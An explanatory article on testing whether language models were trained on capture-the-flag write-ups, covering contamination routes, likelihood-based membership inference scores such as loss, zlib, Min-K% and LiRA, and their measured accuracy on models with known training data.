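# Testing whether a language model was trained on capture-the-flag write-ups: membership inference and completion tests

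## What is a CTF write-up, and how does it get into training data?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle that a player solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. Teams have competed at these puzzles since the DEFCON hacker conference of 1993, and AI developers and researchers now use them to measure how well language models can hack. After a competition, many players publish write-ups explaining how they solved a challenge. Language models learn from public text, which can include these write-ups, so a model may be tested on a challenge whose solution was in its training data. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data.

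Testers can use two kinds of test to look for contamination after a model has been trained. A likelihood test checks whether the model gives unusually high probabilities to the words of a write-up. A completion test checks whether the model can reproduce a withheld part of the write-up.

### An invented challenge and its write-up

Suppose a competition's organisers post a 50-point cryptography puzzle named "The Keeper's Log". Its description reads: "The lighthouse keeper wrote down his password, but he counts everything in steps." The puzzle comes with one file, a diary entry that twice mentions the tower's 17 steps and ends with the line `uvdf{dzeu_kyv_crdg}`. Players know that every flag in this competition has the form `demo{...}`. A player who moves each letter of the last line back 17 places in the alphabet gets `demo{mind_the_lamp}` and submits it. The organisers' server compares the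 string with the stored answer and awards the points.

CTF scoring checks automatically whether the submitted flag matches the correct one, and nobody reads the player's reasoning. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) lists this automatic check among the reasons CTF challenges make good tests for language models. But a model that produces the flag from memory gets the same mark as one that worked it out.

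A week later the player posts a write-up:

> The last line has the same shape as a flag, so only the letters have changed. I lost twenty minutes trying to reverse it and trying keyword ciphers. Then I noticed that the diary gives the number of steps twice. Moving each letter back 17 places gives demo{mind_the_lamp}.

Real write-ups are usually longer and mix prose with code and the output of security tools. Their quality varies a lot. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gathered write-ups from CTFtime, a website that indexes competitions and their solutions, and found that many entries held little more than a link to another site or to a dead code repository. It discarded everything shorter than 1,000 characters.

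The write-up matters more than the description because it contains the method. A model tested on "The Keeper's Log" receives the description in its prompt anyway, so having also seen it in training adds little. The write-up adds the step from the number in the diary to the letter shift, two dead ends to avoid, and the flag. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated penetration testing, similarly distinguishes write-ups from bare collections of attack commands because write-ups record more of the sequence of steps and the reasoning that connects them.

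There is some evidence of how much a write-up's method helps a model when the flag is removed. For *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues put write-ups into the prompts of models attempting the matching challenges. They first removed the flags, and two of them read the matched write-ups to confirm that none remained. The models' success rate rose by up to 64% in relative terms. That is the best case, and the models had the write-ups in their prompts. A later section discusses how a write-up in the training data might raise a score.

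The benefit also seems to depend on how closely the write-up matches the puzzle. Peng and colleagues took six hacking systems that look up outside security knowledge, including write-ups in some cases, and switched the lookup off. Three of the six then scored clearly better, one of them rising from 42 to 57. Judging by the logs, retrieved material that did not fit the target had led the system to try the wrong approach. So a tester should worry most about a write-up of the very challenge in the benchmark, and much less about hacking articles in general.

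### Three benchmarks built from past competitions

Building new CTF challenges is slow work, and most public benchmarks reuse old ones. Three of them recur throughout the research on contamination.

*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, which consists of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice platform. Each task has an instruction, the files the player needs and a hidden flag. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excluded 10 tasks as erroneous, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) also left out some that it classed as unsolvable, so published scores may not cover the same tasks. The benchmark is old for the field but still in use. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) used it to evaluate small models.

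NYU CTF Bench is larger and harder. Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges from CSAW, New York University's annual student competition, and checked by hand that 200 of them, dating from 2017 to 2023, could still be set up and solved.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions to reduce the overlap with training data. Nearly half of the tasks appeared after December 2023, the training data cutoff for seven of the eight models they tested. But a model whose training data extend into 2025 could have been trained on solutions to every Cybench task.

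The benchmarks can leak answers even without write-ups. In InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench, a small file for each challenge contains both the description and the correct flag. The testing software hides the flag from the model during the test, but Shao and colleagues put the whole NYU CTF Bench dataset on GitHub, where anyone can copy it. Cybench is also public, and Zhang and colleagues included a solution script with each task to prove that it can be solved. A model trained on these files would have seen the flag, or a working solution in code, without a player's explanation.

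### Two routes into training

The first route is the general web crawl. Developers collect very large amounts of internet text for a model's first round of training, and this can include a write-up without anyone selecting it. Peng and colleagues note that anything publicly accessible may be included. Write-ups appear on blogs, in CTFtime's index and in code repositories, often in more than one. Cybench's reference list includes public GitHub pages for all four of its competitions, and one of those repositories has "writeups" in its name.

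The share of challenges with a public solution varies by benchmark. *AICrypto* (2025), which tests models on cryptography, reports official solutions online for 85 of its 150 CTF challenges, or 56.67%. This counts only the organisers' own solutions, so the share with any public solution may well be higher. Peng and colleagues describe CHECKMATE, an automated hacking system whose designers avoided testing it on the training platform HackTheBox because so many write-ups of the platform's machines are online. One of Cybench's four competitions is a HackTheBox event.

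Write-ups also get into training data when developers add them deliberately. Developers who want a model to hack better have good reason to do this, because write-ups are among the few plentiful records of how people solve security problems. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists Cipher, a model that its developers trained on 300 HackTheBox write-ups, and describes CTF platforms more generally as having become places for training as well as testing.

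Cyber-Zero is the largest documented case among these projects. After cleaning, its collection held 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions, dating from 2017 to 2025. The models trained on simulated sessions based on the write-ups, not on the write-ups themselves. To produce the sessions, Zhuo and colleagues had one language model play a contestant who saw only the challenge, while another played the computer terminal and could see the write-up and the flag. When the contestant got stuck, the model playing the terminal could give a short hint. Zhuo and colleagues kept the sessions that ended in the correct flag, applied a length limit, and trained on the remaining 9,464. The best resulting model solved 33.4% of the challenges across the three benchmarks, up from 22.0% before training.

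Zhuo and colleagues left out write-ups from every competition that the three benchmarks cover, so this training should not itself have contaminated the scores. Leaving them out would not remove any contamination from the earlier training of Qwen3, the starting model. A session built from a write-up keeps the flag and much of the technique but little of the player's wording. If a less careful developer trained a model on sessions built from write-ups of benchmark competitions, a test that searches for the write-ups' own sentences could easily miss the contamination.

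CTF-Dojo used write-ups more sparingly. The project runs 658 real challenges in software containers and trains models on successful attempts at them. Its researchers collected 8,361 write-ups, but only 252 matched the project's challenges, covering 150 of the 658 (23%). These served as the hints described above, so write-ups again shaped the training data, but the researchers deleted their text from the recorded attempts before training. They then read a random fifth of the attempts to check that the models had not paraphrased the write-ups. They also removed three challenges that appeared in the evaluation benchmarks.

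### The terms that the tests rely on

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The invented write-up contains the phrase "Moving each letter back 17 places". After "back", a model that had never trained on the text might spread the probability across many numbers and give "17" only 0.02. A model that had trained on the text several times might give "17" 0.6.

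Multiplying such probabilities over a whole text soon yields numbers too small to handle, so researchers add up their logarithms instead. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability: about −3.9 for 0.02 and −0.5 for 0.6. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the better the model predicted the token. For a text of *n* tokens,

log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token *n* | all earlier tokens),

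where the bar means "given". Some companies let outsiders read these values for a text of their choice, and many do not.

Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, which produces the base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This later training changes the probabilities the model assigns to text and can make it less likely to continue a document word for word. The training cut-off is the date after which the developer collected no text for the model's training. A write-up first published after that date cannot have been in the data, if the stated date also covers the later stages of training. An earlier write-up may or may not have been in the data, because no crawl collects everything.

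A text that was in the training data is a member, and one that was not is a non-member. Guessing which is which from the model's behaviour is membership inference. A test for it usually gives each text a score, and the tester calls every text above some threshold a member. Suppose that a tester has ten write-ups whose status is known, five members and five non-members, and that a test gives them these scores:

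| | Scores | Called members at 6 or more | Called members at 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members | 10, 9, 7, 6, 3 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Five non-members | 8, 5, 4, 2, 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test classifies as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly classifies as members. At a threshold of 6, these rates are 80% and 20%. Raising the threshold to 9 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but the test then misses three of the five members. With only five non-members, that zero is weak evidence, since a sixth might well have scored above 9.

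The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a test's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The members with scores of 10 and 9 each outscore all five non-members, those with 7 and 6 each outscore four, and the one with 3 outscores two. The member therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.0. A test with a respectable AUC can still be unreliable for a single write-up. In this example, the highest-scoring non-member outscores three of the five members.

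### Why exposure has to be inferred

Anyone who holds the training data can search it. *MiST* (2026), a project that trains models for security work, checked its data against its benchmarks at three points and removed about 3.78% of the candidate samples. It ran these checks because benchmark questions and training texts often come from the same public sources. Its benchmarks are mostly tests of security knowledge rather than CTF challenges, but the same reason applies to CTF challenges.

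Outsiders can seldom check a model's training data for a write-up, because few developers of leading models publish that data. If a solution is public, the model could have been trained on it, though the model's training cut-off date sometimes rules this out. For most write-ups, these two facts aren't enough to determine whether the model was trained on them. An outside tester must infer this from the write-up's text, the model's responses to prompts and, for some models, the token probabilities.

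## How does a likelihood test score a write-up?

In a likelihood test, the tester feeds the write-up into the model once and records the log-probability of each token. A formula then combines these into a single score, which the tester compares with a threshold or with the scores of other texts. The formulas differ mainly in how they treat text that is easy or hard to predict for reasons unrelated to training.

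### Loss

The simplest score is the loss, which is the mean log-probability with its sign reversed. For a text of *n* tokens,

loss = −log p(text) / *n*,

where log p(text) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

A low loss means the model predicted the text well. Training adjusts a model to lower its loss on the training texts, so a member should tend to have a lower loss than a similar non-member. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.2 is a perplexity of about 3.3, the same as choosing at random among 3.3 equally likely tokens.

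But many texts have a low loss even if the model was never trained on them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate 200,000 texts and examined those with the lowest perplexity. Some were memorised, including the full text of the MIT software licence. Many others were not, and most of these false positives repeated a phrase over and over. GPT-2 also gave high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 in order, which is little evidence that it was trained on any particular document.

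### Correcting for easy text

One remedy is to divide the loss by a separate measure of how simple the text is. Carlini and colleagues used zlib, a standard compression program that shortens a text by replacing repeated strings with pointers to an earlier copy:

zlib score = loss / compressed length in bits.

A low score counts as evidence of training. Suppose a write-up contains a block of near-identical lines of tool output, with a loss of 0.6 and a compressed length of 640 bits. An equally long passage of the player's own prose has a loss of 1.2 and compresses to 2,400 bits. The tool output looks more like a member on loss alone. Dividing each loss by the compressed length gives zlib scores of about 0.0009 for the tool output and 0.0005 for the prose, so the prose now looks more like a member.

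The zlib score works only when the passages are about equally long. The loss is an average per token, while the compressed length grows with the text, so a long write-up gets a lower score than a short one just because it is longer. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem because all their samples were 256 tokens long. A more important weakness for write-ups is that zlib detects repetition only within the passage, so template code that appears on thousands of web pages, but only once in the write-up, compresses about as poorly as original code.

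A second language model can correct for template code, because it has probably trained on the same templates. The tester computes

reference score = loss under the tested model − loss under the reference model

and treats a strongly negative value as evidence of training. Researchers write this comparison in more than one way. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) uses the ratio of the two perplexities, whose logarithm is the difference above, while Carlini and colleagues used the ratio of the two losses. If the two models divide text into tokens differently, their per-token averages are not comparable, and the tester should compare total log-probabilities for the same passage instead.

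The ideal reference model would be trained on the same kinds of text as the tested model, but without the write-up. Outsiders almost never have one. Carlini and colleagues used smaller versions of GPT-2, conjecturing that a smaller model has less capacity to memorise rare texts. But a smaller model is also usually worse at predicting text about security, so the larger model could have a lower loss on a write-up even if neither was trained on it.

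Choosing the reference model is also a problem. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Min-K%++* that the reference scores published for one widely used set of test texts came from trying eight reference models and keeping the best. A tester can pick the best model this way only with texts whose membership in the training data is already known.

Some scores use altered copies of the text in place of a second model. Carlini and colleagues compared a text's perplexity with that of the same text in lower case, since a memorised text depends on its exact capitals. This works poorly for write-ups, because lower-casing breaks code and encoded strings whether or not the model trained on the text. The neighbour method swaps some of the words for plausible alternatives and compares the original's loss with the average loss of the altered copies. It has to run the model on every copy, and in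 one comparison by Zhang and colleagues it took about 25 times as much computation as the other methods.

### Scoring only the hardest tokens

Most tokens in a text are easy for any competent model, so they add little to the comparison between members and non-members. Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced, ignores them. The idea is that an unseen text probably contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer of these surprises. The score is

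Min-K% = mean log-probability of the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities.

A score closer to zero is evidence of training. Shi and colleagues tried values of *k* from 10 to 50 on one model, found that 20 worked best, and kept it for all their other experiments.

As an example, take ten tokens from an invented cryptography write-up. A nonce is a number that a cipher should use only once. Two models give these log-probabilities:

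| | This | works | because | the | nonce | was | repeated | , | so | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −4.0 | −0.2 | −6.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second model | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

For the first model, the ten values add up to −12.0, so the mean is −1.2 and the loss is 1.2. Min-20% averages the lowest two of the ten values, −6.0 and −4.0, which gives −5.0. For the second model, the total is −5.0, the mean is −0.5 and the Min-20% score is (−2.0 − 1.0)/2 = −1.5. The models differ by 0.7 on the mean and by 3.5 on Min-20%. The Min-20% gap is larger because that score leaves out the eight tokens that have the same values for both models.

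The second model may have trained on this write-up, or it may equally have learned from many other pages about ciphers that repeating a nonce is a classic mistake. Either could explain why it gave "repeated" a probability of 0.37 where the first model gave 0.0025. Using the first model as the reference does not help, because the ten numbers and the reference score, 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, are the same in both cases. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general weakness of scores built on likelihood alone, because a model can predict an unseen text well by generalising from related ones.

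Min-K%++ refines Min-K% by comparing each token with the alternatives the model considered at that position. For each token it computes

*z* = (log p(token | earlier tokens) − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average log-probability of the possible next tokens, each weighted by its own probability, and σ is the standard deviation around that average. The final score is the mean of the lowest *k*% of the *z* values.

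Suppose that the actual next token has a probability of 0.2 at two positions. At the first, nine other tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally. At the second, one other token has the whole 0.8. Min-K% gives both positions the same value, −1.6. The *z* value is about +2 at the first, where the actual token is the most likely one, and −2 at the second, where the other token is far more likely.

The theoretical case for this is suggestive but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues argue that training tends to place training examples at or near local peaks of the model's probability, so a small change to an example makes it less likely. They derive this for continuous data and illustrate it with an image model, where changing a pixel of a training image lowered its likelihood. For text, they assume that the same holds when a token is replaced with another.

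Two variants appeared in 2026. Kwak and Kim's *Gap-K%* measures how far each token's log-probability falls below that of the model's most likely token, and divides the gap by σ. It then averages over neighbouring tokens and takes the lowest *k*%. Ke and colleagues' free-energy score takes each token's loss, subtracts a fraction of the model's uncertainty at that position, and averages the results over the first occurrence of each distinct token.

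### What a write-up's tokens can reveal

Researchers have developed and tested most of these scores on ordinary prose such as Wikipedia articles. A write-up is a mixture of several kinds of text, which behave very differently under a likelihood test. Consider an invented fragment, in which LampScan stands for a popular analysis tool:

> LampScan 2.1 starting. Use --help for options.
> buffer found at 0x7c41d09be320
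> The challenge says "the keeper never rests". I took that for a hint about a timer and wasted an hour on it.

The first line is a banner that the tool prints every time it runs. If thousands of web pages contain it, any model trained on web text will predict it almost perfectly. The same is true of the opening lines of a typical exploit script, which load the usual libraries and connect to the server. These tokens lower the loss of every write-up that includes them, so a write-up with a lot of standard code can look more like a member than one that is mostly original prose.

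Even original code contains many forced tokens. Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2026), in their survey *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models*, link code's rigid structure to a high rate of false positives in membership inference. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, tried to remove the forced tokens from the score. They compiled 47 rules of Python, such as the rule that an opening bracket needs a closing one, and averaged only over the tokens that these rules do not determine. They report better detection than with standard scores. However, their non-member code dates from 2024 or later and their member code comes from a dataset released in 2021, so changes in how people write Python may explain some of the improvement. The printed formula also appears to classify the *less* predictable functions as members, so its direction needs checking before reuse.

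By contrast, security knowledge does not help a model guess the address in the second line of the fragment. The address has twelve hexadecimal digits after the 0x, and if they are random there are about 281 trillion possibilities. A model that gives the full address a probability of even 1% has almost certainly trained on a text containing it. Models do memorise material like this. Carlini and colleagues recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, and classed 79 as log files and error reports and 35 as random-looking strings, such as long identifiers and encoded data.

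A low probability on the address, however, is weak evidence against membership, because a model may have trained on the write-up once and retained nothing of the address. Min-K% is particularly vulnerable to this because it averages only the least likely tokens. In a 300-token write-up, Min-20% uses 60 tokens, and a dump of raw memory contents can easily supply all of them. The score then reflects the dump rather than what the player wrote. Min-K%++ should be less affected, since a random digit is about as likely as its alternatives, though dividing by a very small σ can make the *z* values erratic.

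A model can also assign a high probability to a random-looking string without having trained on the write-up. The string may be a program's default load address, which appears in many unrelated texts. If a string appears twice in a write-up, the model can copy it the second time, so a tester should score only its first occurrence, as the free-energy score does with every token.

Flags need the most care because a model may predict them without having trained on the write-up. The opening `demo{` is the same for every challenge in the competition, and the words inside may be guessable after the first few. A write-up of "The Keeper's Log" that quotes the scrambled line and explains the 17-place shift contains everything needed to work out the flag, so a capable model might predict it from that text. The model might also have learned the flag from a benchmark's public files rather than from a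 write-up.

The third line of the fragment quotes the challenge description, which may also appear on the competition's website, in the benchmark's repository and in every other player's write-up. If the model predicts this line well, the description was probably in the training data, but the tester can't tell whether the solution was too. Source code quoted from the challenge files has the same problem.

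The remaining tokens are the player's own account of the wrong guess about a timer and the wasted hour, along with the code's comments and variable names. They are less predictable than a banner and, unlike an address, have some structure a model can learn. They are also unlikely to appear anywhere except in copies of this write-up.

### Choosing and splitting the passages

A tester can give the model the complete write-up, so that each token has its normal context, and then average over only selected tokens. The player's prose, comments and distinctive names are best for the main score. Random strings are better scored separately, because a high probability on them is much more informative than a low one. Banners, standard code and quoted challenge text are best left out.

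Some support for this comes from a 2026 competition in which teams tried to identify the code files that a model had trained on. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning method, SERSEM, which gave less weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names and quoted strings. SERSEM clearly outperformed plain loss, but it also used the model's internal activations, so the weighting may explain only part of the improvement. A simpler entry, which adjusted the mean log-probability for repetitive code, did no better than plain loss in the final evaluation on the same model.

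Long write-ups usually need splitting, either because they exceed the model's input limit or because an average over the whole text would hide a short memorised passage. To find such passages, Carlini and colleagues slid a 50-token window along the text and kept the lowest perplexity. In a raw write-up, the window with the lowest perplexity would probably be the tool banner, so the tester has to remove standard text first or compare each window with a reference model.

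Very short passages give the test little evidence. Shi and colleagues found that detection improved as passages grew from 32 to 256 words, but Ke and colleagues found that detection with the Min-K%++ score got worse between 128 and 256 words on the same collection of texts. Cutting a long text down to its opening can also make detection worse. According to Katzy and colleagues, one team in the code competition found that using only the first 200 or 300 tokens of each file reduced performance. The opening is an especially poor choice for write-ups because it often consists of the challenge's name, points value and description.

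Shi and colleagues used a better method on books. They took 100 random 512-word passages from each book, scored every passage, and reported the share that passed a threshold. They had set the threshold beforehand, using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 published too recently to be in the training data. Few write-ups are long enough for 100 such passages, but a tester can divide one into consecutive, equal passages of a few hundred tokens and supply the preceding text as context, so that the first tokens of each passage do not get artificially low probabilities.

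The tester should also decide in advance how to combine the passage scores. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 5% of non-member passages, and an unseen write-up has 20 passages. If their scores were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Passages by the same player about the same puzzle are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but calling a write-up a member because one passage crosses the threshold would still produce many errors. This lack of independence also makes 20 high-scoring passages from one write-up much weaker evidence than high scores from 20 different write-ups.

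### Access to the probabilities

All of these scores require token probabilities for text that the tester supplies. Loss, the zlib score and Min-K% use only the probability of each token in the text, and the reference score also needs those probabilities from a second model. Min-K%++, Gap-K% and the free-energy score need the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which determine μ, σ and the model's uncertainty. Researchers call it grey-box access when the tester can read a model's output probabilities but not its internal workings. Anyone with suitable hardware can compute every score described here for an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its parameters for download.

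Commercial interfaces are more restrictive. OpenAI's older completions interface has an `echo` setting, which returns the prompt along with the reply, and a `logprobs` setting, which adds log-probabilities. Together they could provide what a likelihood test needs. OpenAI's Python library lists gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the base models davinci-002 and babbage-002 for this interface. Users reported that OpenAI had stopped allowing the combination for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which left only the base models.

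That option is closing or has already closed. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page lists the model as deprecated, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for 2026 also includes customised versions of both base models. An unofficial list, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three. The option only ever covered models far older than those whose hacking ability is now in question.

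A likelihood test on any other commercial model requires an interface that returns log-probabilities for the prompt. Log-probabilities for the model's reply are not enough, because the write-up is in the prompt. A list of the few most likely next tokens is also inadequate. A tester could feed in the write-up one token at a time and look up each actual token in the list, but the list would often omit rare tokens, which are the ones Min-K% uses. If an interface returns only text, the tester has to use a completion test instead.

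## How accurate are likelihood tests when the training data are known?

Researchers need a model with published training data to measure how often a likelihood test is right, because they must know which texts are members. They also need non-members of the same kind. Otherwise a test can score well just by distinguishing old text from new, or careful writing from careless. Several early reports of AUCs above 0.7 used non-members that were newer than the members. When researchers remove such differences, most tests do only a little better than guessing on ordinary text.

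### Five tests on the Pile

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, code and other text. The main experiments used models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The members came from the Pile's training portion, and the non-members came from the portion its creators had held back for testing. Each sample was at most 200 words long.

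The team computed five of the scores described in the previous section: loss, zlib, the reference score, the neighbour method and Min-K%. Every AUC was below 0.6 for every source except code from GitHub. On samples from the whole Pile, the 12-billion-parameter model gave an AUC of 0.513 for loss, 0.515 for zlib, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the reference score. AUCs were slightly higher for larger models, with the reference score's AUC rising from 0.511 for the smallest model to 0.558 for the largest.

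Even the 0.558 is slightly higher than a tester without known members could expect, because Duan and colleagues used the best of eight reference models, which such a tester could not identify.

### Why training leaves so little trace

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a language model trains on a huge amount of text, usually for about one epoch (a full pass through the training data). A write-up that appears once among hundreds of billions of tokens changes the parameters only slightly, and the model mostly learns patterns that also help it predict unseen text.

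Two experiments tested this. The first used copies of the Pythia models that EleutherAI had saved during training, with members always taken from the most recent 100 training steps so that the model had little time to forget them. For most model sizes, the AUC started near 0.5, rose sharply within a few thousand steps, and then fell as the model trained on more text. The researchers suggest that a model overfits more easily while it has seen little text for its size. The second experiment used a separate family of models whose developers had repeated the same data for different numbers of epochs. In these models, the AUC rose steadily with the number of epochs.

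The other explanation is that members and non-members are not clearly distinct, because a text can be absent from the training data while many of its phrases are present. The team measured the share of seven-word sequences in each non-member that also appeared in the Pile's training portion. The share averaged 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for biomedical papers and 76.9% for GitHub code.

They then replaced the non-members with ones in which at most 20% of the seven-word sequences overlapped with the training data. The AUCs for loss on the 12-billion-parameter model rose as follows:

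| Source | Ordinary non-members | Low-overlap non-members |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.574 |
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.527 | 0.787 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.878 |

This supports the explanation less than it seems to, because a biomedical paper that shares few phrases with other biomedical papers is unusual, and a model would probably find it hard to predict for that reason alone. Duan and colleagues say this themselves and advise against building benchmarks this way. Overlap also poorly explains the differences between sources, since GitHub code had the highest overlap of the sources they measured but was the easiest to classify.

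Write-ups probably blur the line in the same way, because so many of them share commands and standard code.

Edited copies cause a related problem. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in member texts with similar ones and scored the altered versions. A loss threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary non-members flagged only 0.8% of the altered preprints and 0.5% of the altered Wikipedia passages. The altered texts therefore looked less like training data than the non-members did. A player's own corrections would probably distort the score less than automatic substitutions, since people usually edit a text to make it read better. Still, a tester should look for the version of a write-up that was online before the model's training cut-off, rather than assume that today's copy will do.

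### What thousands of purpose-built models can detect

These results left open whether the tests were too crude or the signal was too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* with the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), a test that requires much more computation. They trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from C4, a public collection of web pages.

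LiRA needs many reference models that differ from the tested model only in which texts they trained on. The researchers started with a fixed collection of texts and trained each model on a different random half of it. For any one text, therefore, about half of the reference models had trained on it and half had not. They recorded the text's loss under both groups and then asked which group the tested model's loss fitted better:

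LiRA score = probability of this loss if the model trained on the text / probability of this loss if it did not.

A score of 1 means that the loss is not evidence for or against training. Suppose that a text's loss averages 2.30 among the models that trained on it and 2.34 among the others, and that both groups have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the tested model's loss is 2.31, the score is about 1.17, which is only slight evidence that it trained on the text. If every text had a gap of this size, the AUC would be about 0.71.

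This is a much fairer comparison than an ordinary reference score because it accounts for how predictable each text is. It also takes far more compute. The AUC kept improving with more reference models and levelled off at around 128. Only a large developer could train that many versions of a leading model to test for particular write-ups.

Under normal training conditions, LiRA was clearly but only modestly better than guessing. Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes for one epoch, with 20 training tokens per parameter, a widely used rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC was 0.689 at 302 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million, and 0.553 at about 1 billion, the largest size. The researchers had expected roughly equal results across sizes and could not fully explain the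 drop.

The tests reached higher accuracy only when training was less typical. The AUC was 0.744 for a 44-million-parameter model trained twice on half of the data, compared with 0.620 for the same model trained once on all of it, although both runs processed the same number of tokens. For a 140-million-parameter model, training for ten epochs raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. These results agree with the earlier one for repeated data, and suggest that a write-up that appears several times in training would be easier to detect than one that appears once.

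The results for individual texts were less reassuring than the averages. For many members, the test had close to a 50% chance of being right, and its verdict could change with the random order of the training data. Longer texts and those that came late in training were generally easier to identify. Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members, 287 were not members.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the model could reproduce the 713 members it had trained on, prompting it with the first 50 tokens of each to produce the next 50. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So a likelihood test and a completion test can give different results for the same text even when both work correctly.

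The researchers present their results as an upper limit on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. That seems right for web text and models of up to 1 billion parameters, but later results on mathematics show that the limit doesn't hold for every model and every kind of text.

### Matching members and non-members in OLMo 2

The most careful comparison so far is *OLMO-DETECT*, by Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that introduced Min-K%. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the data for every stage of training. The stages are pre-training; mid-training, which is shorter and uses selected, higher-quality text; and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, partly by rewarding correct answers to problems. The benchmark covers nine groups of texts from across these stages. Each group has about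 217,000 tokens of text that was in the training data (members) and the same amount that was not (non-members).

The non-members had to come from the same source as the members. For some groups, Shi and colleagues used text that the source's creators had held back. For others, they used text that OLMo 2's developers had rejected. For example, the developers kept only Stack Exchange questions with at least three votes and answers with at least five. The researchers chose members that barely met the standard and non-members that barely missed it, so that the two sets were of similar quality.

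They next searched OLMo 2's entire training data for every 13-word sequence in each candidate non-member and discarded any candidate with 20% or more of its sequences in the data. The remaining texts had an average overlap of 5.31%. An earlier benchmark by Duan and colleagues had discarded only candidates with more than 80% overlap.

Finally, they chose members that resembled the non-members. A computer search began with a random selection of members and swapped texts in and out, mostly keeping swaps that made the two sets more alike. The sets had to contain the same number of texts and nearly the same number of tokens. The search also matched how often each word appeared and, where dates were available, their average and spread.

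To check the matching, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate members from non-members using only the words in the texts, without OLMo 2. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every group, about the same as random guessing.

The results may still be biased, because removing candidates that share long phrases with the training data may leave unusually original texts, as it did in the experiment on the Pile. A classifier that uses only individual words would not detect that a text contains fewer stock phrases. Any such bias would probably make the tests look more accurate than they are.

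### The results across 18 methods

Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on four instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Fifteen methods were unsupervised, meaning they need no labelled examples, and three were supervised, meaning they learn from texts whose membership is known. The best unsupervised method, zlib, had an average AUC of 0.68, and the average for all 15 was 0.58. Min-K% scored 0.66, plain loss 0.65, and Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, 0.56. The researchers suspect that Min-K%++'s adjustment for the alternative tokens at each position also removes part of the signal.

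Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest corrections, came first, but the benchmark left out methods that need a second model, such as the reference score. Two methods that ask the model to complete or recognise a text both had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing.

Labelled examples did not help much. The best supervised method also reached 0.68 when it trained on examples from the group it was tested on, but its score fell to 0.61 when it trained on the other eight groups. A detector trained on public Wikipedia or code datasets would therefore probably be less accurate on write-ups than one trained on labelled write-ups.

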